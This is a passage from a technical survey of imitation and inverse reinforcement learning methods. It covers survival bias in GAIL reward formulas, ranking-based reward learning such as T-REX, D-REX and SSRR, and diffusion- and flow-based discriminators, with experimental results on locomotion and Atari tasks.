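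Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, made a cleaner comparison by running GAIL with and without the absorbing state. In Lunar Lander, they started the learner from a position that the demonstrations never visited. Landing ends the episode, and their uncorrected GAIL used log D, which rewards ending it. That version landed successfully 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the demonstrator. With the absorbing state, GAIL's success rate fell to 67%, so its apparent advantage over the demonstrator depended on a bias toward ending the episode that happened to suit the task. The advantage was also small, given that the learner's figure came from its best 100 consecutive episodes in training. From the usual starting position, the two versions scored 95% and 93%.

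In the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders, where each lost life counted as the end of an episode, the uncorrected GAIL used −log(1 − D) and outperformed the corrected version. Reddy and colleagues describe the uncorrected version as "accidentally biased in the right way". The same bias should have helped in a car racing game, where a crash ends the episode, but neither version learned to drive.

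### Scores without demonstrations

Removing the demonstrations measures survival bias more directly. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every pair, which made the reward a constant 0.69, and trained a Hopper on it. The Hopper reached a return of about 1,000, roughly what it would earn by balancing in place. This was a third of the demonstrator's return and better than behavior cloning.

Brown and colleagues ran a similar check on Atari games, with a reward of +1 per step. The rewards learned by their method, D-REX, were always positive on Atari, so they wanted to know whether it had learned anything beyond a bonus for staying alive.

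| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 624 |

The constant reward beat the average demonstration in four of the seven games and the best demonstration in three. In those games, exceeding the demonstrator is weak evidence that a method has inferred the demonstrator's intentions. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because an agent in them can prolong an episode indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX outscored the constant reward in every game except Pong, so its learned reward contained more than a survival bonus.

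### The same task with opposite rewards

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of small diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test for these biases. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep going in the first and stop as soon as possible in the second. An unbiased method should do well in both, because the demonstrations show the right behavior for each task.

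They tested three publicly available implementations of GAIL. Two matched the demonstrator in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random actions in EarlyTerm−, where their agents kept the episode going even though the demonstrations ended it. The third had the opposite bias, succeeding in EarlyTerm− and failing in EarlyTerm+. A published GAIL result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which implementation produced it.

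The tests also exposed a problem with a method outside adversarial imitation, which learns its reward from comparisons between equally long segments of behavior. In these tasks, all such segments have the same true return, so the comparisons provided no information. The reward stayed at its random initialization, and the results ranged from the demonstrator's level to that of random actions, depending on the seed.

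### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, propose the reward log D − log(1 − D) without an absorbing state. They call it neutral because it can be positive or negative. Suppose the discriminator is perfect, so the reward is R for the demonstrator's action in each state and −R for any other. To avoid finishing, the learner has to alternate between wrong and right actions, so each gain only makes up for an earlier loss, and finishing always earns more. If wrong actions earned 0 instead of −R, looping forever would earn more than finishing whenever the discount factor exceeded 0.618.

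The comparison of the rewards used five grid navigation tasks. In the first two, only success ends an episode early. In the other three, opening the wrong door or touching lava also ends it early. The table shows success rates over 60 attempts, from three seeds.

| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Avoiding lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
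| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The constant reward was enough to solve the empty room without demonstrations. When the robot had to choose the red door from four, using the absorbing state succeeded about as often as opening doors at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to every ending leading to the same absorbing state. If most of the total reward comes from that state, opening the wrong door yields almost as much reward as opening the right one.

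The neutral reward's success did not carry over to locomotion. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks. The table gives some of the results for GAIL with five demonstrations, with returns normalized so that successful imitation scores about 1.

| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
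| −log(1 − D) | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| D | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| e^D | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 1.11 |
| log D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| Neutral | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.11 |

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought, because −log(1 − D) worked on all six tasks. But three of the tasks in the table reward survival, so the bias would have helped on those. The HalfCheetah results support this reading, because nothing ends an episode early in that task and all eight formulas scored between 1.09 and 1.11, including those that failed completely on Hopper.

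A positive reward isn't sufficient, though. The formula e^D gives a reward of at least 1 even for pairs that look nothing like the demonstrator's, and Wang suspects this harms early training. Results also depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. On another walking task, the neutral reward did poorly with the algorithm used for the table but very well with a different one.

### The problem in recent work

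The choice of sign still matters in current robotics. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improve a large pretrained robot policy with a reward based on how much more likely a cloned policy is to take an action than a uniformly random one. This reward is positive for the demonstrator's actions in familiar states, negative for other actions there and zero in unfamiliar states, so it can take either sign, like the neutral reward. Some of their reinforcement learning baselines instead use a constant reward of −1 per step, because the aim is to finish as quickly as possible. A constant penalty works if only success ends an episode early, but it adds a preference for speed that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

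In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human supervisor can stop a robot, which ends the episode. In one run, the reward learned from these interventions was always zero. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, because being stopped cut it off from all later reward, and its success rate collapsed. The method therefore treats an intervention as a truncation, so the estimated value of the next state still counts.

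*Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds a related error in methods that learn to reach goals by predicting which states will follow an action. Suppose one action is always safe and puts the agent at the goal in 20% of future steps. Another causes an immediate crash half the time, but otherwise puts the agent at the goal in 30% of future steps. The risky action looks better if only the steps that happened are counted, but its figure falls to 15% when the steps lost to crashes are included. Correcting for the chance of survival improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks.

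### GAIL on Hopper and HalfCheetah

In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, GAIL had an average return of 2,700 on Hopper, above the demonstrator's 1,029 and its best demonstration's 1,168. On HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 85 against the demonstrator's 188. Both GAIL figures come from the best of three seeds. Survival bias would explain the difference, because a Hopper earns more by staying upright, while falling does not end a HalfCheetah episode. Brown and colleagues used the default GAIL code from the OpenAI Baselines library. Reddy and colleagues adapted their Atari version of GAIL from the same library, and they give its reward as −log(1 − D).

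For example, a demonstrator that hops forward at 2 meters per second earns about 3 per step, so it would score about 1,000 if it fell after a third of the episode. A learner that copied the same hop but stayed up for 900 steps would score 2,700. The Hopper trained on a constant reward reached only about 1,000, so staying up would not be enough, and the learner would also have to learn the hop from the demonstrations.

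The demonstrator may not have fallen, however. Brown and colleagues describe the cloning data as one trajectory of 1,000 steps, the length of a full Hopper episode, but they report different average and best returns, which implies several episodes. If the demonstrator never fell, the bonus accounts for nearly all of its 1,029 points, and GAIL's advantage must have come from speed.

The pattern was also reversed in Shah and colleagues' focused satisficing experiments, where GAIL scored below the average demonstration on Hopper (601 against 858) and well above it on HalfCheetah (1,595 against 686). Survival bias is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the 2,700. Brown and colleagues did not run GAIL on Hopper with a learned reward for the absorbing state, which would have isolated the effect.

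## Rewards learned from ranked trajectories

Suppose the robot on the floor of squares takes three walks of 10, 14 and 30 steps, and someone ranks them from shortest to longest, with the shortest as the best. If the learned reward is a fixed amount c per step, c has to be negative, because the ranking requires 10c > 14c > 30c. An 8-step walk then scores higher than all three, although nobody demonstrated one. The learned reward can therefore extend the trend in the ranking beyond the best demonstration.

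This extension is still a guess, because a reward of 3 for a 10-step walk, 2 for a 14-step walk, 1 for a 30-step walk and 0 for any other walk fits the ranking just as well. The reward the learner infers for an 8-step walk depends on the kinds of reward function it considers.

### How rankings reduce ambiguity

Brown and colleagues illustrate the value of rankings in the D-REX paper with a choice between three actions. The first is best, and the third is far worse than the second. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the others fully explains an optimal demonstrator, but it makes the second and third equally bad. If the first action stopped working, the learner would have no reason to prefer the second to the third. Ranking all three outcomes fixes this by placing the second above the third.

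If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between two trajectories rules out every set of weights that orders them wrongly. Brown and colleagues show that each random comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons remove 99%. This result assumes that the comparisons are correct and drawn at random from all possible pairs of trajectories. Real comparisons usually involve similar trajectories, so many of them rule out the same rewards.

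### T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea in a method called T-REX. T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state, so that higher-ranked trajectories have higher total reward, and then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. It does not require the demonstrator's actions.

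Let R_i and R_j be the total learned rewards of two trajectories, with j ranked higher. The loss for the pair is

−log[exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))].

The fraction is the predicted probability that j is better. If R_i = 1 and R_j = 2, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the totals reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so any reward that orders all the pairs correctly has a lower loss.

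T-REX usually trains on short segments of equal length, and each segment inherits the rank of its trajectory. Because the segments are equally long, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes the totals of any two segments by the same amount and leaves the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether an extra step raises or lowers the total reward, and survival bias depends on this. On Atari games, T-REX also maps the reward to a value between 0 and 1, so an extra step always raises the total.

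In the main experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true returns. The table shows the distance covered in locomotion tasks, averaged over five training runs.

| Task and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weakest set | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, strongest set | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
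| Hopper, weakest set | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, strongest set | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, weakest set | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, strongest set | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

On Hopper, T-REX nearly matched a policy trained on the true reward. On Ant, with the stronger demonstrations, it traveled less than a seventh as far as the best demonstration. The learned reward also tracked the true return less closely on Ant. In all three tasks, the learner directly received the true reward's penalty for large torques, but that penalty alone did not produce forward movement.

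For each Atari game, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations by a partly trained program. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with rankings from online workers, who watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance. The scores come from the best of three seeds.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true rankings | T-REX, workers' rankings | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
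| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when trained on true rankings and in five when trained on the workers' rankings. The accuracy of the rankings did not reliably predict success. T-REX did well on Beam Rider, where 63% of pairs were in the right order, but badly on Pong, where 80% were.

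When trained on demonstrations from human novices, ranked by score, T-REX beat the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It failed in Ms Pacman and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 against the best novice's 2,600. Both of these games, like Hero, require finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

Rankings can also come from the order in which a program produced its trajectories while learning. In most of the locomotion tests, this worked about as well as ranking by true return. But it requires a demonstrator that was improving, and a typical set of recordings has no such order.

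### Making the rankings with noise

D-REX creates its own rankings:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, a random action replaces the clone's choice with probability ε.
3. Rank the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward.

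Brown and colleagues used five trajectories at each of 20 noise levels from 0 to 95% for locomotion, and 20 trajectories at each of five levels from 2% to 100% for Atari. The ranked trajectories range from the clone's performance down to random play, so the values the learned reward assigns to behavior better than the clone's are extrapolations. Features that become more common as the noise falls tend to receive a higher reward, while features equally common at every level have little effect.

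For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues also added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these, agents sometimes sat at the start screen collecting a small learned reward for staying alive. In Enduro and Seaquest, where doing nothing prolongs the episode, part of D-REX's advantage over a reward of +1 per step may therefore come from the added recordings rather than the noise rankings.

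### A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also prove when a learned reward is accurate enough to guarantee an improvement. Let m be the largest error in the learned reward at any state. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Their Theorem 1 guarantees that the learned policy beats the demonstrations' average if

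J(optimal policy) − J(demonstrations) > f + 2m/(1 − γ).

J is the discounted return under the true reward. The policy-optimization term f is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the optimal policy and the learned policy.

With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.05, the last term is 2 × 0.05/0.01 = 10, so the demonstrator must fall short of the optimum by more than 10 + f. If the true reward is between 0 and 1 per step, the highest possible discounted return is 100, so 10 is a substantial gap.

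The 10 comes from errors in the learned reward. An error of 0.05 at every step adds up to at most 5, so in the worst case the learned reward undervalues the optimal policy by 5 and overvalues the learned policy by 5. The two policies could then score equally under the learned reward even though the optimal policy is better by 10. The term f allows for any remaining difference in their learned-reward scores. If reinforcement learning found the best policy for the learned reward, the optimal policy could not score higher under that reward, and f would be unnecessary.

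If f = 1, a demonstrator 12 below the optimum meets the condition, but one 8 below does not. The learner may still beat the second demonstrator, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Demonstrator A's discounted shortfall is only about 1.8, so even with f = 0, the guarantee holds only if the error is below about 0.009 per step, less than 1% of the penalty for a step.

Checking the condition requires the true reward, because the optimal return, the demonstrations' return and m all depend on that reward. The theorem explains why a poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, but nobody can use it to predict whether D-REX will work on a new task.

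### D-REX's scores

The table gives the average over 20 trials for the best of three seeds, with the standard deviation in the last column.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 1,574 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | 96 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 2,222 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 16.5 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 88.4 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 9.8 |
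| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 7,434 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 4.4 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 501 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. Its HalfCheetah result is more convincing than its Hopper result, where its returns varied widely and GAIL scored higher. A survival bonus could not have helped on HalfCheetah. The cloned policy used to produce the rankings scored only −116 there, yet the policy trained on the learned reward scored 973.

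In Pong, D-REX did worse than the clone, which averaged 8.6. T-REX's learned reward for Pong favored long games without a clear winner, and a similar flaw in D-REX's reward may explain its result.

The Q\*bert score came from a known loophole in the game that gives nearly unlimited points. A policy trained with a reward of +1 per step also scored highly. T-REX's Q\*bert policy scored by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge, which no demonstration showed. T-REX's learned reward matched the true returns poorly, so it is doubtful that either method got its Q\*bert score by working out what the demonstrator wanted.

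### Does more noise make behavior worse?

D-REX's rankings are correct only if the clone gets worse as the noise increases. Brown and colleagues found that average returns fell nearly steadily in their locomotion tasks and Atari games. They also give a simple model in which the clone chooses the best of k actions with probability β. At noise level ε, the chance of a wrong action is

(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(k − 1)/k.

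For demonstrator A, β = 0.8 and k = 5, so the chance of a wrong action rises from 20% without noise to 50% at ε = 0.5 and 80% at ε = 1. This chance increases with ε only if β is above 1/k, so a clone that chooses the best action less often than chance would improve with noise.

Getting stuck is a more common problem. Brown and colleagues found that clones without added noise often froze in Atari games, for instance by never releasing a new ball in Breakout. A little noise frees them, so the Atari noise levels started at 2%. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which instead estimates differences in skill within mixed data, warns that performance may not decline steadily with noise in more complex tasks.

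A correct ranking can also fail to reveal the demonstrator's mistake. A pauses 20% of the time, and a random choice among the five actions is a pause equally often. In the squares A recorded, the clone therefore pauses 20% of the time at every noise level, so the rankings don't directly show that pausing is bad. The learner would have to infer that from the fact that less noisy walks make more progress.

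Demonstrator B's detour is a harder case. After its first move up, B takes a shortest route to the goal, so noise usually makes its walks longer, as D-REX assumes. But B's clone always starts by moving up, and only a random action can make it go right instead. If a noisy run takes the direct route in eight steps, D-REX still ranks it below the noise-free detour. The upper row is also more common in the highest-ranked runs, so the learned reward may favor it. A reward that depended only on the number of steps would avoid this, but someone would have to choose that restriction.

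### Fitting the noise curve

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. In their example of three trajectories, the total learned rewards of the best and worst are fixed, say at 100 and 0. The ranking loss is then lowest when the middle trajectory's total is 50, whether its noise level was 1% or 50%. A real network fits many trajectories at once and won't give exactly the midpoint, but the loss still ignores the size of the noise.

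Chen and colleagues measured how noise affected trained policies in five Atari games and five locomotion tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, which they describe by

σ(η) = c/(1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level and the other four symbols are numbers to fit. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. These policies had trained to convergence on the true reward, however, so the measurements do not show that noise affects a mediocre clone in the same way.

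SSRR first trains an adversarial learner with noise to get a rough reward and policy. It runs this policy at different noise levels, scores the runs with the rough reward and fits a curve of score against noise level. It then trains a new reward whose total over each run matches the curve at that run's noise level. Finally, it trains a policy on the new reward.

The table shows the correlation between learned and true returns. The middle column gives D-REX the same noisy runs as SSRR.

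| Task | D-REX, runs from a clone | D-REX, SSRR's runs | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

D-REX also did well on Hopper when it used the better runs, so most of the improvement there came from the runs. On Ant, the better runs made D-REX worse, so the improvement came from the fitted curve.

Policies trained on SSRR's rewards outscored the best demonstrations on HalfCheetah (2,853 to 1,085), Hopper (3,298 to 1,253) and Ant (3,944 to 1,202). But for both SSRR and D-REX, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, a choice a real imitation learner could not make. They also stopped episodes from ending early in Hopper and Ant, because otherwise any positive constant reward would have correlated almost perfectly with the true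 return. SSRR's gains therefore cannot come from making episodes last longer.

SSRR also learned a table tennis stroke on a real robot arm from five demonstrations given by guiding the arm by hand. The robot's returns were 32% faster than the demonstrated ones. Chen and colleagues report 40% more topspin, although the downward acceleration they measured, which includes gravity, rose by only 14%. These figures come from ten successful strokes. The robot may have been less reliable than the demonstrator, since it succeeded in 75% of its attempts, whereas all five demonstrations cleared the net.

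### Later methods and tests

Several later methods also use more than the order of the noise levels. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) adds the distance between the policies that produced the trajectories. In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, Huo, Wang and Xu (2023) assume that a demonstrator misjudges the reward by a random amount each time it acts. With a particular distribution for these errors, the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, but not always. Huo, Wang and Xu derive a condition for beating the demonstrator that does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

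Their method, LERP, still adds noise to a clone's actions. It changes the predicted probability that the less noisy run j is better than the noisier run i to

1 / (1 + exp(−(R_j − R_i)/√(log η_i − log η_j))).

For noise levels of 5% and 10%, the square root is 0.83. For 5% and 95%, it is 1.72, so the learned totals must differ about twice as much to produce the same probability. The method therefore learns larger differences in reward for larger differences in noise.

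Over nine trials per task, LERP did better than the other imitation methods on 10 of 12 tasks. It averaged 2,809 on Hopper, compared with 1,541 for D-REX. Both played Pong poorly, scoring −8.2 and −20.6. D-REX scored higher than LERP on Q*bert.

Huo and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on unseen Hopper runs by a better program. The correlation with the true return fell from above 0.99 for both rewards on the original demonstrations to −0.624 for LERP and −0.909 for D-REX, so both tended to score the better runs lower. A policy can evidently beat its demonstrator on Hopper even when the learned reward extrapolates in the wrong direction, perhaps because staying upright earns a lot of the true reward.

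Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*. Their simulated demonstrators used two consistent strategies for the same task, and no episode ended early. Their method, REPRESENT, extends SSRR by splitting the reward into a part that all strategies share and a part for each strategy. It requires each demonstration to be labeled with its strategy. The table gives average returns over five trials, with REPRESENT's policy trained on the shared reward.

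| Task | Average demonstration | D-REX | REPRESENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,393 | 0.9 | 1,692 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,208 | 3,149 | 3,540 |
| Double pendulum | 1,040 | 83 | 9,351 |

D-REX failed completely on Hopper but did very well on HalfCheetah. The mixture of strategies is a likelier cause of the Hopper failure than the missing early endings, because Chen and colleagues had obtained a score of 1,574 from D-REX on Hopper without early endings. However, they had also selected the best reward.

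Xue and colleagues trained SSRR on one strategy at a time. It roughly matched the demonstrator for both Hopper strategies. On HalfCheetah, it scored 2,014 to the demonstrator's 1,173 for one strategy, and −256 to the demonstrator's 1,243 for the other. REPRESENT outperformed the demonstrators in all these cases, but its shared reward could still include a mistake common to every strategy.

SSRR has not clearly replaced D-REX. *SPLASH!* (2025), a method for long tasks against an opponent, builds on D-REX because SSRR's adversarial step requires a lot of computation and tends to work poorly with high-dimensional inputs. According to the paper, assuming an S-shaped curve may also bias the learned reward.

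### What suboptimal demonstrations can identify

Rankings cannot separate demonstrators who are equally good in different ways, such as A and B. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the ranking with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. They keep every reward consistent with all these limits and call this the feasible reward set. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

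For example, suppose B falls at most 2 steps short of optimal. Consider rewards of −1 per step plus a bonus b for each of B's eight moves along the upper row. B earns −10 + 8b and the direct route earns −8, so B looks better whenever b is above 0.25. The 2-step limit does not exclude these rewards, because they make B look optimal.

A second demonstrator, C, makes the same detour one row below the direct route and also falls at most 2 short. C earns −10, with no bonus. If b is above 0.25, B's detour beats C's route by 8b, which is more than 2, so C's limit excludes exactly those rewards that favor B's detour. Together the two demonstrators rule out the mistaken preference, even though neither took the direct route. If C's limit were 4, bonuses between 0.25 and 0.5 would remain possible, and the learner could still prefer B's detour.

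Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even without a near-optimal demonstrator, the truly optimal policy can be optimal or nearly optimal under every feasible reward. This requires demonstrators varied enough to rule out every seriously misleading reward, and limits on their shortfalls that are close to the actual values. They also construct cases in which ranking methods like T-REX and D-REX keep a fixed error while the error bound for the feasible set becomes as small as desired.

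Some ambiguity always remains. For example, a constant reward is feasible for any data. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favors the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The error was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one reward to all the recordings, the error barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. They left out the ranking method, which needs a strict order and, they say, did worse. They did not report the returns of policies trained on the learned rewards.

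Like rankings, the limits are extra information. Setting them requires knowing roughly how far each demonstrator is from an optimum that nobody has shown. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, but this needs an independent way to judge the learned behavior.

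## Rewards built from diffusion and flow models

Some newer methods try to learn more from the demonstrations alone, without rankings or limits on shortfalls, by using diffusion and flow-matching models, which also underlie many image and video generators. Most of these methods keep GAIL's training loop but replace its discriminator, on the theory that a plain classifier models the demonstrator's behavior too crudely.

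### How a prediction error measures unfamiliarity

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a data point x, here a state-action pair written as a list of numbers, and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise step t increases. A network predicts ε from x_t and t, and training minimizes the squared error of that prediction. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, but a discriminator needs only the prediction error.

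The network can separate noise from data only if it has learned where the data usually lie. Suppose every recorded torque is 0.3 and ᾱ_t is 0.5. A perfectly trained network then treats any deviation from 0.3 as noise. Its error is zero when the clean torque is 0.3, but when the clean torque is 0.8, its noise estimate is off by 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. Real recordings vary, so even familiar pairs have some error, but unfamiliar pairs usually have more.

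Flow matching replaces the noise steps with a straight line from a random point x₀ to a data point x₁. At time t between 0 and 1, the position on the line is x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The network predicts the velocity x₁ − x₀ from that position. In the torque example, the squared error halfway along the line is 0 for a torque of 0.3 and 1 for a torque of 0.8.

### DiffAIL

*DiffAIL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turns the denoising error into a discriminator, D = exp(−error). An error of 0.1 gives D = 0.90, and an error of 1 gives D = 0.37. As in GAIL, the network is trained to raise D on the demonstrator's state-action pairs and lower it on the learner's. The reward is −log(1 − D), averaged over ten noise steps, so errors of 0.1 and 1 would give rewards of about 2.35 and 0.46.

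It is important to train the model on the learner's pairs as well as the demonstrations. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* warns that a policy can exploit a model trained only on demonstrations and then frozen, by finding states that have a low denoising error but look nothing like the demonstrator's.

Wang and colleagues gave each method one 1,000-step demonstration and used five seeds. ValueDICE and CFIL are other methods for matching the demonstrator's occupancy.

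| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,402 | 4,463 | 4,228 | 6,717 |
| Cloning | 2,376 | 2,782 | 2,942 | 1,091 |
| GAIL | 2,916 | 4,383 | 4,530 | 1,943 |
| ValueDICE | 2,455 | 4,735 | 3,782 | 4,607 |
| CFIL | 3,235 | 4,977 | 4,222 | 5,040 |
| DiffAIL | 3,382 | 5,362 | 5,143 | 6,292 |

DiffAIL beat the demonstrator by 20% on HalfCheetah and 22% on Ant. Wang and colleagues report in their table that GAIL also beat the demonstrator on Ant and that ValueDICE and CFIL did so on HalfCheetah, although they write that only DiffAIL did.

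The table reports each method's best performance during training. Identifying the best evaluation requires the true return, which a real imitation learner does not have, and the highest of about 50 scores will be partly due to luck. But luck is unlikely to explain DiffAIL's whole advantage, because its margins of about 900 points are more than nine times the standard deviation between seeds. Survival bias can't explain it either, because HalfCheetah episodes never end early and the Ant recordings all lasted the full 1,000 steps, so the learner could not have outlasted the demonstrator.

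Wang and colleagues attribute DiffAIL's results to a discriminator that captures the demonstrator's behavior more accurately. That could explain why DiffAIL came closer to the demonstrator on Hopper and Walker2d. It does not explain well why the learner exceeded the demonstrator, because a more accurate discriminator penalizes any departure from the demonstrator's behavior, including improvements. The learner may have done better by smoothing out some of the demonstrator's random mistakes, but the experiments do not test this.

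The DiffAIL paper also tested whether the discriminator recognizes unfamiliar trajectories from the same demonstrator. After training on four trajectories, DiffAIL's discriminator gave a score of at least 0.5 to between 93% and 99% of the state-action pairs in 36 others, compared with between 82% and 91% for GAIL. This test doesn't show whether the discriminator rejects other behavior, since one that gave 0.5 to everything would score 100%. The correlation between learned and true returns is more informative. Across the four tasks, it was at least 0.97 for DiffAIL, while for GAIL it ranged from −0.89 to 0.97. Training on HalfCheetah took 6.2 hours with DiffAIL and 3.1 with GAIL.

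*SD2AIL* (2025) uses a similar discriminator and averages D over the noise steps before computing the reward. It also adds synthetic demonstrations from a diffusion model to the recorded ones.

### A second label

In DiffAIL, D can be low just because a pair is hard to predict. DRAIL, the method in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2024), addresses this by giving the network a label for whose behavior it should expect. Each pair then has two errors, L₁ with the demonstrator's label and L₀ with the learner's, and

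D = 1 / (1 + exp(L₁ − L₀)).

If L₁ = 1.0 and L₀ = 1.5, D is 0.62, because the pair fits the demonstrator better than the learner. DiffAIL's formula would give 0.37 for the same error of 1.0. In DRAIL, anything that makes a pair equally hard to predict under both labels cancels out. DRAIL saves computation by estimating each error from a single random noise step.

Its reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to L₀ − L₁ and can be positive or negative. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts the same discriminator to score state transitions, but uses the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Survival bias therefore still depends on the reward formula and on how episodes end, even with a diffusion discriminator.

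### FM-IRL

Wan and colleagues replace the diffusion model with flow matching in FM-IRL. For a pair x₁ = (s,a) and a label c, they define the distance

Dist(s,a|c) = E[‖v(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²],

where v is the network's predicted velocity and the average is over random starting points x₀ and times t. They estimate it from 100 random draws. With c = 1 for the demonstrator and c = 0 for the learner, the discriminator is

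D = exp(−Dist(s,a|1)) / [exp(−Dist(s,a|1)) + exp(−Dist(s,a|0))].

The reward has the same form as DRAIL's:

r(s,a) = log D − log(1 − D) = Dist(s,a|0) − Dist(s,a|1).

A pair that is 0.4 from the demonstrator's data and 0.6 from the learner's has a reward of 0.2. If the distances were swapped, the reward would be −0.2.

A flow model could also serve as the policy, but it needs many small steps to produce each action, and it is hard to train a network through such a long chain with reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues tried three ways of training a flow policy with reinforcement learning in Maze2d, all with access to the true reward. The most promising reached about 33% success and then declined. FM-IRL instead trains a small, ordinary "student" network to act and uses the flow model as a "teacher" only during training.

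The student's objective combines the learned reward with a penalty:

maximize E[Σ γ^k r(s,a)] − β · E[‖a_π − a_G‖²].

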